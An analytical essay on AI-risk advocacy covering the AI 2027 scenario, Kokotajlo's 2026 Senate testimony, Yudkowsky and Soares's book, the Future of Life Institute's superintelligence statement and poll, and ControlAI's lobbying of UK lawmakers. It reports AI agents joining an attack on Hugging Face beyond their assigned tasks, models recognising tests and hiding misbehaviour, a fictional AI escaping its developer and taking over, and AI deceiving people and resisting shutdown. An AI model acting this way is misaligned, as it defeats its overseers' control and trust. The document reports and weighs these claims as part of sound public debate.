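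Eli Lifland and his co-authors present *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific possibility is valuable even if it is unlikely. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

Choosing the most likely event at every step also tends to make a scenario's timeline too fast, because it leaves out individually unlikely shocks that would delay AI. When a reader wrote an alternative story that included such shocks, the AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. It gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made up of the most likely events would include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is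 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so at least one of them probably happens.

The authors also argue that concreteness exposes mistakes. They invited critics to bet against them, which nobody could do with the extinction statement, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the authors' $100 that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

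AI 2027 predicts a single dominant American company, which already looks doubtful. Max Harms, who liked the scenario overall, objected in 2025 that he expected several companies in close competition. The authors replied that most industries have a leader and that a lead of a few months would become a large gap during an intelligence explosion. By September 2026, Kokotajlo himself was describing a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

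### From a website to Washington

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, puts being correct first, explaining its ideas to a wide audience second, and reaching particular powerful groups, such as politicians, perhaps third. In the first few weeks after publication, the authors appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. One long interview drew 166,000 views. They also spoke at Harvard and OpenAI and invited people who work on AI policy to play their tabletop exercise.

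Vice President JD Vance discussed the scenario in May 2025 with Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America paused and that Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

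Some people who wanted a pause were encouraged that a vice president had treated it as an open question, since competition with China had dominated American technology policy for years. Others thought the scenario had failed, because Vance had apparently finished it with the race in mind. The interview is firm evidence that the scenario reached him but weak evidence of how it affected his views, because Douthat raised the pause and Vance could have given the same answer without reading it.

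Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley on 30 September 2026, amid wider alarm in Washington that month. In his five-minute statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told senators that AI was now writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies were starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

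The statement contained much of the scenario's argument. Kokotajlo compared the humans at a fully automated AI company to a board of directors that has to rely on its employees' explanations, as *AI 2027* also does. He warned that models were learning to recognise tests, that researchers were losing the ability to read models' reasoning, and that skilled hacking could help an AI hide its misbehaviour. But he did not name the scenario or mention China. He told senators about a race between two American companies, which Congress could slow without first making a deal with Beijing.

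Kokotajlo also cited a real incident to the senators. In July, about a thousand OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents had known this was outside their assigned tasks and had done it anyway, despite reasonable scores on earlier safety tests.

He also made two requests, which the scenario had deliberately left out. He wanted the companies to be far more open, and complained that the independent evaluator METR had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents and had spent just six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted the companies to use much less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half, and the rest for safety work and serving customers. A senator could turn either request into a bill. It is harder to credit *AI 2027* with the invitation to testify. The scenario had made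 Kokotajlo famous, but he was also a former OpenAI employee, and the Hugging Face attack would have given senators a reason to hold a hearing even without the scenario.

European governments play a small role in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain keeps its best models from the British and the EU, and European leaders respond to the leak mainly by holding summits to demand a pause. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has written five scenarios for European policymakers, ranging from a rapid take-off to a plateau in AI progress. Presenting five scenarios together makes readers less likely to mistake one for the think tank's forecast, but it leaves busy officials without a single story to remember.

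### A forecast, a plan or a warning about China

*AI 2027* states that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is accuracy. Many readers read it as a forecast and argued about whether it would come true. Yoshua Bengio noted that nobody can know the future, but recommended the scenario because he thought a story of this kind could help people notice important questions.

Other readers saw the scenario as a plan. In *AGI probably not 2027*, SE Gyges argued that OpenBrain closely resembled OpenAI and that the story amounted to propaganda for the company. Gyges accepted that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, but thought he had kept most of its assumptions, above all that computing power decides who wins. In the slowdown ending, the government closes OpenBrain's rivals and gives it their computers, which would be an excellent result for OpenAI.

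Gyges also objected to China's role in the scenario. The Chinese AI is untrustworthy in both endings, while the American one becomes trustworthy in the hopeful ending. A reader could easily conclude that keeping AI safe and keeping America ahead are the same thing. Gyges thought the arms-race thriller overshadowed the safety message, and cited Vance's answer as proof.

One of the scenario's authors responded that he disagreed with most of the critique. Gyges had also misread at least one detail, taking the early multiplier of 1.5 to mean that OpenBrain was progressing 50% faster than its competitors, when it compares OpenBrain's progress with what it would be without AI. Gyges later conceded the mistake but still doubted that AI coding assistants would speed up research that much.

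The plot gives some support to both sides of the argument over racing China. In the race ending, fear of China leads the committee to keep using Agent-4, and the president then rejects a pause that China has asked for. Read to its conclusion, this ending is a warning against racing. In the slowdown ending, America slows down briefly, seizes enough computing power to stay ahead and finishes with obvious control of a world government. A reader could reasonably conclude that people survive because America won. AI 2027 says that its authors would not recommend many of the choices made in either branch, but this warning is in an expandable box outside the main story.

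Saffron Huang, a researcher who works on public involvement in AI, argued soon after publication that making a frightening outcome seem unavoidable, while obscuring the points at which people could act, makes that outcome more likely. AI 2027 already included a footnote in which the authors denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the events would not happen. But a government could still read the story and start racing to develop AI, whatever the authors hoped. Vance's worry about China shows how that might happen, although the government he served in was already competing.

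The team later published a separate set of proposals. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten called *AI 2027* a forecast and the new work a "wish-list", and doubted that any American president could carry it out. Publishing the proposals separately makes it clearer what the team wants, but many more people may read the story than read them.

### Could research really speed up that much?

The most important technical dispute is about how much AI can speed up AI research. Steve Newman, a software engineer, noted that AI 2027 forecasts that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. He calculated that this required a speed-up of about 250 times. He then applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If 5% of AI research cannot be sped up, the whole can never go more than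 20 times faster. For a speed-up of 250 times, that part has to be smaller than 0.4%. Newman expected at least one bottleneck to be larger than that.

AI 2027 endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that once AI is better than the best humans at every part of AI research, no task remains that only slow humans can do. He agreed that computing power for experiments could still be a serious limit, but thought that much better judgement about which experiments to run, and flawless execution, could make the same computers more than 100 times as useful. Nobody has yet seen research judgement that far beyond the human range, so this part of the forecast remains a guess.

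Critics also attacked the mathematics behind the dates. AI 2027 relied partly on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of this length takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The model then predicts AI that can do tasks of unlimited length by the end of that period, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start.

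Peter Johnson, an early critic, joked that the forecast would give the same result for "a sloth with an abacus". A writer known as titotal, who works in computational physics, developed the objection in a long critique in June 2025. The authors admitted that they had implemented the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty way", but maintained that such a trend was a real possibility and that a separate forecast had influenced them more. In December 2025 they also replaced a graph on the website because they had produced the original curve incorrectly. These faults weakened the evidence for an early date but had less bearing on what would happen once AI could do the research.

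Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, objected on political grounds. He expected a public backlash to slow progress. He doubted that companies could keep raising enormous sums without selling powerful products widely, and he thought those sales would provoke the backlash. The authors replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors interested for that long. They pointed to a company valued at $30 billion that had never released a product. This disagreement also depends on speed, because investors and voters would have much more time to react if the explosion took five years instead of one.

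### A year in the title

The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the authors started writing. By publication their medians were later, but they kept 2027 because they still considered it the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. They never agreed that it would probably exist by then. Someone might, for example, give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 8%, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2030. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

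In July 2025 the authors moved their median date for the superhuman coder later by a year and a half, though they still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. In November they added a note near the top of the scenario stressing that they did not know when human-level AI would arrive, but they kept the title.

Critics used the delay against the forecasters. In *The AGI Race Is Real. The 2027 Deadline Is Marketing*, a personal blog post from June 2026, Rabatin wrote that they had already moved the date back to 2032. The blog is not influential, but the headline shows how readily a date can become the easiest part of the argument to attack. Moving the date from 2027 to 2032 does not settle whether a company could detect an AI that was deceiving it, though the five extra years would help people prepare if they used them.

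By the autumn, the authors' estimates had moved sharply earlier. Kokotajlo told the Senate there was an even chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

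These dates refer to different milestones, so a list of them exaggerates how often the authors changed their minds. Still, their credibility now depends more on what happens in 2027 than it did when they chose the title. If the year ends without AI that can replace the best researchers, opponents will quote the title, and their criticism of the authors' forecasting will be fair. In the race ending, people are similarly making fun of AI safety researchers by 2028 because the disasters they predicted have not happened, and officials trust Agent-5 even more as a result.

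### The forecast about Gallup's poll

"AI 2027" also predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even after AI had become an expert hacker. It gave two reasons: companies would keep the most alarming abilities secret, and the poll is "hard to move". Climate change, for example, had recently scored just 1%, though many people worry about it. The experiment by Yeager and colleagues on the wording of such questions supports the second reason.

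It is too early to judge the forecast, but mentions are starting from a low level. Gallup recorded less than 1% for its technology category in July 2026, and only one of the seven monthly results in the same table reached 1%. Mentions would have to roughly quadruple from September's 1% to reach 4% next year.

*AI 2027* also gives a much higher figure for late 2027. After the whistleblower's leak, 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem, and in the slowdown ending this puts AI first in Gallup's poll. The two figures are compatible if 4% applies to the months of secrecy and 20% to the months after the leak, but anyone checking the forecast will need to know which month to use. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 96 forecasters answered *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* for January 2028. Their combined estimate was 11.7%, almost three times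 the 4% figure.

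## The 2025 calls to ban superintelligence: a book and a statement

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project tried to show one path to catastrophe month by month. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody can predict the path, but that the outcome is easy to predict. They argued this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published in September 2025, and demanded an international halt to work on more powerful AI. They also spelled out how governments should enforce the halt, which some reviewers found the hardest part to accept. Five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to ban superintelligence. The statement left out enforcement, and people who agree on little else signed it.

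### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In the book, he and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with how companies make AI. Engineers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers improve, but they cannot tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. The two argue that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will come to act as if it wants things, because a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles succeeds more often than one that gives up.

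They then argue that the AI's wants will not match what its trainers intended. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy that taste without supplying the energy it evolved to find. An observer of early humans could hardly have predicted this, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's preferences to be at least as hard to foresee.

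An AI with such preferences could come into conflict with people without hating them. It would want energy and materials that people also use, and it would have a reason to stop them from building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would certainly lose the conflict, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a top chess program without being able to guess its moves.

The last step of the argument is that people get only one attempt. Engineers can test safety methods on AI that is too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first AI that is strong enough, and nobody can correct a failure afterwards. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers cannot repair once it has left Earth.

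These steps form a chain, like the steps of a scenario forecast. Suppose a reader gives a 90% chance to each of five claims: that AI will develop wants, that they will differ from ours, that they will leave no room for people, that the AI would win, and that there will be no second attempt. The chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That would be a terrifying risk for any technology, but the title's claim requires every step to be nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares do think that each one is.

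The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and eventually kills everyone. The book presents this story as one possible course of events and does not base its conclusion on it.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do

They want a treaty that puts the most powerful AI chips in sites that inspectors can monitor. Because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, they would set the limit very low, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also make it illegal to publish research that makes AI training more efficient, since better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country refused to stop and diplomacy failed, they would have other countries destroy its data centres, even if it had nuclear weapons.

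This proposal goes much further than the six-month pause. It is also much clearer, because inspectors can count chips, whereas the pause letter never defined "more powerful than GPT-4".

### Endorsements and reviews

The authors gathered advance praise from people outside AI, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actor Stephen Fry and the nuclear arms expert Jon Wolfsthal. They also asked supporters to order copies early to help the book become a bestseller, and it reached the *New York Times* list. One endorser, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he doubted AI would cause human extinction, but that his doubt might be a failure of imagination. Readers who see a general's name on the book could easily assume he agrees with its title.

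Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book's tone. David Shariatmadari in *The Guardian* found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche in the *New York Times* compared its digressions to the talk of annoying students on mushrooms. Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the authors' solutions were even more far-fetched than the extinction they were meant to prevent. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and shares much of the authors' worry, thought the Sable story read too much like science fiction.

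The philosopher William MacAskill made a more detailed case against the argument. He thought the comparison with evolution was weak because AI developers can choose what a system learns from, test it and partly examine its internal workings, none of which evolution could do. He also thought that an AI with somewhat wrong values might not try to take over. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the claim that humanity gets only one attempt relies on a sudden jump in AI ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that even gradual progress has to pass a first point at which an AI could take over, and that lessons from before that point may not apply after it. This is probably the most important disagreement about the book, and nobody can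 settle it by studying today's systems alone.

Sceptics of AI progress reject the argument's starting assumption, that a hyper-capable machine will exist. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport accused people who argue this way of assuming such a machine so that they need not explain how anyone would build it. He wrote that he would start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinced him that scientists were close to cloning dinosaurs. Part of his evidence was that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. That evidence is now out of date, since Kokotajlo told senators in September 2026 that AI was writing almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI.

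### A talk at Harvard

Reviews show what a few professional readers thought. The Harvard event of March 2026 gives some evidence of how the argument affects other people, although the audience heard a talk about the book and may not have read it. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as the possibility that chatbots understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

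Kestin and Soares wrote the study, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Before and after the talk, they asked all attendees how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies continued "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also gives a mean, which rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are ranked from lowest to highest. Because it can only be the midpoint of one of the seven ranges, a few people near the middle can raise it by 20 points by moving up. Most attendees (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

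| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers and the self-described experts moved in opposite directions, but the experts' 20% is only two people out of ten, which could easily be chance. The decline in the effect across the groups is better evidence because it draws on the whole audience. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them, so one would expect this pattern whether or not the arguments are right. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

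Attendees also rated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, or by about three people, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a YouGov poll of American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement.

Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, and it is also why the results do not show how typical voters would respond to the talk. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys. Forty answered only the first, and if some of them left unimpressed, the reported effect is too large.

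The study had no control group, which would have been a similar set of people who answered the same questions twice but heard something else in between, such as a talk by a sceptic. The change in answers could therefore have come from Soares's arguments, from spending an hour thinking about AI, or from a wish to be polite to the speaker. Anonymity reduces this pressure to be polite but does not remove it. The study also had no later survey, so it cannot show whether the change lasted or whether anyone wrote to a lawmaker.

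### One sentence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and with "strong public buy-in". A short preamble praises other AI tools and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction.

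Having learned from 2023, the institute kept the text nearly as short as the sentence on extinction but still made a demand. The demand doesn't cover ordinary AI products, so signatories can use a chatbot without seeming inconsistent. The AI blogger thezvi wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that opponents had used the pause letter for years to mock anyone worried about AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. He regretted having welcomed that letter, but he signed the new statement.

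Soares signed too, although he would have worded it differently. Fry and Wolfsthal, who had endorsed his book, were also among the signatories.

### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety relied on the authority of AI experts and company heads. The institute also recruited famous experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it wanted public figures with followings among different parts of the American public too. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that the organisers sought Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement when Trump's White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI.

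Religious leaders had a similar role. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, an early supporter of Trump, and names Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The signature of Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and once America's most senior military officer, made it harder to dismiss the signatories as people who don't care about national security.

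Most of these people know no more about AI than a well-read voter, so their names add little evidence that the danger is real. But conservatives and churchgoers who see the names learn that people like them can hold this view. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that the argument had until then mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". He wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the American government stepped in.

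The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Tegmark had written to all the major American ones without expecting them to sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that the names of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were missing, as were those of Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, and Musk had signed the pause letter. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis should have signed because each had said he would slow down, or wished for more time, if circumstances allowed. A ban that applied to every company would create those circumstances, but it would also forbid what their companies were trying to build, which the 2023 sentence did not.

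Some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The White House was hostile to such warnings. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, its science director had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week before the launch. The article discloses that Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

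The coalition held together at least well enough that in September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator behind a bill to ban superintelligence, both spoke at the institute's conference in Washington, according to Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026).

### Counting the signatures

The number of signatories rose quickly. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 on launch day, and Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported more than 1,000 that morning. The institute announced over 15,000 by the evening and almost 65,000 in its October newsletter.

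Later totals are harder to interpret. The statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a copy of the petition on the campaign site Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) noticed that Ekō seemed to check names less strictly. The institute's list of open letters gives a total of 134,015. The two figures may come from different dates, but the institute does not explain the difference.

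False names like those of 2023 do not seem to have appeared among the famous signatories. The Future of Life Institute says it confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review every published name. Even a list without false names or duplicates could not show that most Americans agreed, so the institute needed other evidence for that claim.

### The organisers' own poll

The institute released the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed, and that only 5% supported the "status quo". It presented the results as its own research, and Nolan wrote that the institute had conducted the poll.

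Respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first read a description of superhuman AI, defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Its examples included designing better AI and outmanoeuvring human organisations in a military campaign. They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents also rated six benefits and six risks, including human extinction.

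On how superhuman AI should be developed, the answers fell into these groups:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Positions the firm called "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The 64% is the sum of the top two rows. Nolan reported it as the share who wanted to wait until superintelligence was provably safe, but almost half of them chose "never", so no proof of safety would satisfy them. People who chose either answer would support a ban today, so the institute can fairly cite the full 64% in support of its statement.

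The 5% is the share who chose "as quickly as possible", an answer the institute equated with the status quo. About 11% chose normal business processes, which many people would consider a better description of how companies develop AI now. Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got this number by counting everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including the ambiguous group and those who chose normal business processes.

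Bryson Gillette also had respondents rate several policies separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Among people who knew least about what AI can do, these were the two most popular choices, but 39% supported unrestricted development. Some respondents probably agreed with policies that contradict each other, which is a known weakness of asking people to rate one proposal at a time.

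The institute highlighted that people who knew more about AI wanted stricter safeguards. On superhuman AI, 72% of those who scored highest on a quiz about current AI wanted to wait or never build it, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already believed safety researchers' warnings would tend to get these two questions right, so the quiz partly measured agreement with those warnings. People who described themselves as advanced or expert were actually more open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favour.

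The firm gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points and says it selected respondents at random. It recruited them by text message and from an online panel, and panels usually consist of people who have volunteered to take surveys. The margin covers only random sampling error, not any difference between such volunteers and everyone else, or the effect of the description respondents read. The report also gives inconsistent figures for support for developing expert-level AI under current conditions, with just under one in ten in its summary and 17% in its detailed results.

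An organiser that pays for a poll can choose the definitions, the options and the headline. That doesn't make the answers false, and the institute published many results that did not support its position, including the support for unrestricted development. It also called for independent researchers to repeat the work. A gap as wide as 64% to 16% is unlikely to come from wording alone. The poll is decent evidence that most Americans prefer caution once someone has described superhuman AI to them. It cannot show how many had thought about the subject before, or would care about it when voting. The fieldwork ended more than two weeks before the launch, so the poll also cannot show whether the statement persuaded anyone.

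### Who decides when the ban ends?

Critics quickly pointed out that the institute had defined neither condition. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 60% of AI researchers or 95%, with or without those who work for the companies. "Strong public buy-in" is just as vague. Only 16% of Americans had bought in to superhuman AI by the poll's definition, but the institute did not say what share would be enough, or whether Chinese and Indian opinion would count. One of thezvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever.

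Dean Ball made the most influential version of this objection. He had been a White House AI adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that the statement felt good to sign only because it left out how the ban would work. Enforcing the ban would require worldwide coordination, and he feared this meant a global body with almost unchecked power. Waiting for proof of safety especially troubled him, because he could not see how researchers could produce the proof without doing the work the ban would forbid.

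Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. He is right, since an inspector can see a child in a factory, while nobody can be sure in advance that a particular training run will produce superintelligence. Alexander defended the statement as a way for people to learn that others share their view before they work out a plan. Kokotajlo, who also signed, agreed that it was not a detailed policy and suspected that its conditions were a compromise to win over people like Ball.

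The reply about child labour is good enough for a declaration of principle, but lawmakers would need more, and the signatories had not agreed on what they were demanding. Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. But the text he signed calls for a prohibition. thezvi read it as a rule against any step with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, and pointed out that such a rule should impose very little burden for years if sceptics were right that superintelligence was far away.

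Yudkowsky and Soares had already proposed a limit of eight chips, which inspectors could check. Many of the people who signed the institute's statement would probably have refused to sign one that included this limit. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide which work to forbid before superintelligence exists.

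## ControlAI's campaign among UK lawmakers

In late 2024 the campaign group ControlAI, which had no contacts in Parliament, began sending UK lawmakers unsolicited emails asking for meetings about the risk of extinction from AI. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its campaign statement. In September one of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. The government has refused to support the bill.

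Andrea Miotti founded and runs the nonprofit ControlAI. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The group's strategy is to brief everyone involved in making laws and then ask each of them to take a public position.

### From a cold email to a signature

Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, evaluated the campaign in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them under the name lgonza. They describe it as a five-stage funnel: contact, briefing, signature, public statement and action in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, explains how the early stages worked. She gave the briefings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About a third of the lawmakers she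 briefed were MPs, a third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

At first she looked for lawmakers with an interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to lawmakers who had shown no interest worked better than she expected, because few of them had anyone to research the subject. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. She followed up relentlessly, and reports that nobody was angry and some people thanked her. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask which colleague might also be interested.

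Briefings lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez opened them by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. Lawmakers who are simply told that AI could cause extinction ask how, and she did not think a policy adviser had the authority to answer convincingly. She explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were and pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers also noticed Bill Gates's name.

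She waited until then to explain what worried these people. She told lawmakers that engineers grow AI rather than build it, so even its makers do not really understand how it works. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. She kept the arguments short so that lawmakers who signed could later defend their decision without her help.

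García Martínez also brought newspaper articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll ControlAI had helped design. In the poll, 87% of British respondents supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release. She used it to show that constituents cared, although it measured agreement with a proposal, not how high people rank AI among their concerns.

Staff then asked the lawmaker to sign, and the group published the names of those who agreed. It also offers its supporters advice on debates, amendments and bills.

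### What lawmakers knew and doubted

García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT or a similar system for simple tasks, such as helping with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Someone with that experience has trouble imagining how the same technology could threaten anyone. Lawmakers and their staff welcomed the chance to ask what they called silly questions.

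Some lawmakers suspected that technology bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez thought this was fair, but replied that scientists with no such motive had given the same warning and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One lawmaker was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, since "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking such people whether boards always work perfectly. Others saw little hope of governments managing something as powerful as advanced AI when they could not even get videos of suicides off the internet. She answered that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology.

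Most of these doubts concerned companies and governments rather than the technical argument. The main exception was a belief that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. García Martínez explained that it would only need to work out that deception served its goals better than doing what its developers intended.

Her account is the best available description of these conversations, but she was trying to persuade the people she describes. She points out that lawmakers are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she trusted actions, such as a signature or an introduction to a colleague, more than compliments.

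### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

In ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They praise specialised AI for science and medicine, but add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

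The first paragraph is true whether or not AI could cause extinction, because it only reports what other people have said. A lawmaker challenged on it can point to the Nobel laureates. García Martínez accurately writes that signatories "acknowledged the concern" about extinction. The Torchbearer evaluators describe the text as "recognising AI extinction risk", but a careful signatory could deny having recognised that risk.

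Signatories take more responsibility for the second paragraph, where they claim, without citing anyone, that superintelligence "would" rather than "might" compromise security. The company heads who signed the 2023 sentence did not make this claim, and their companies are trying to build superintelligence.

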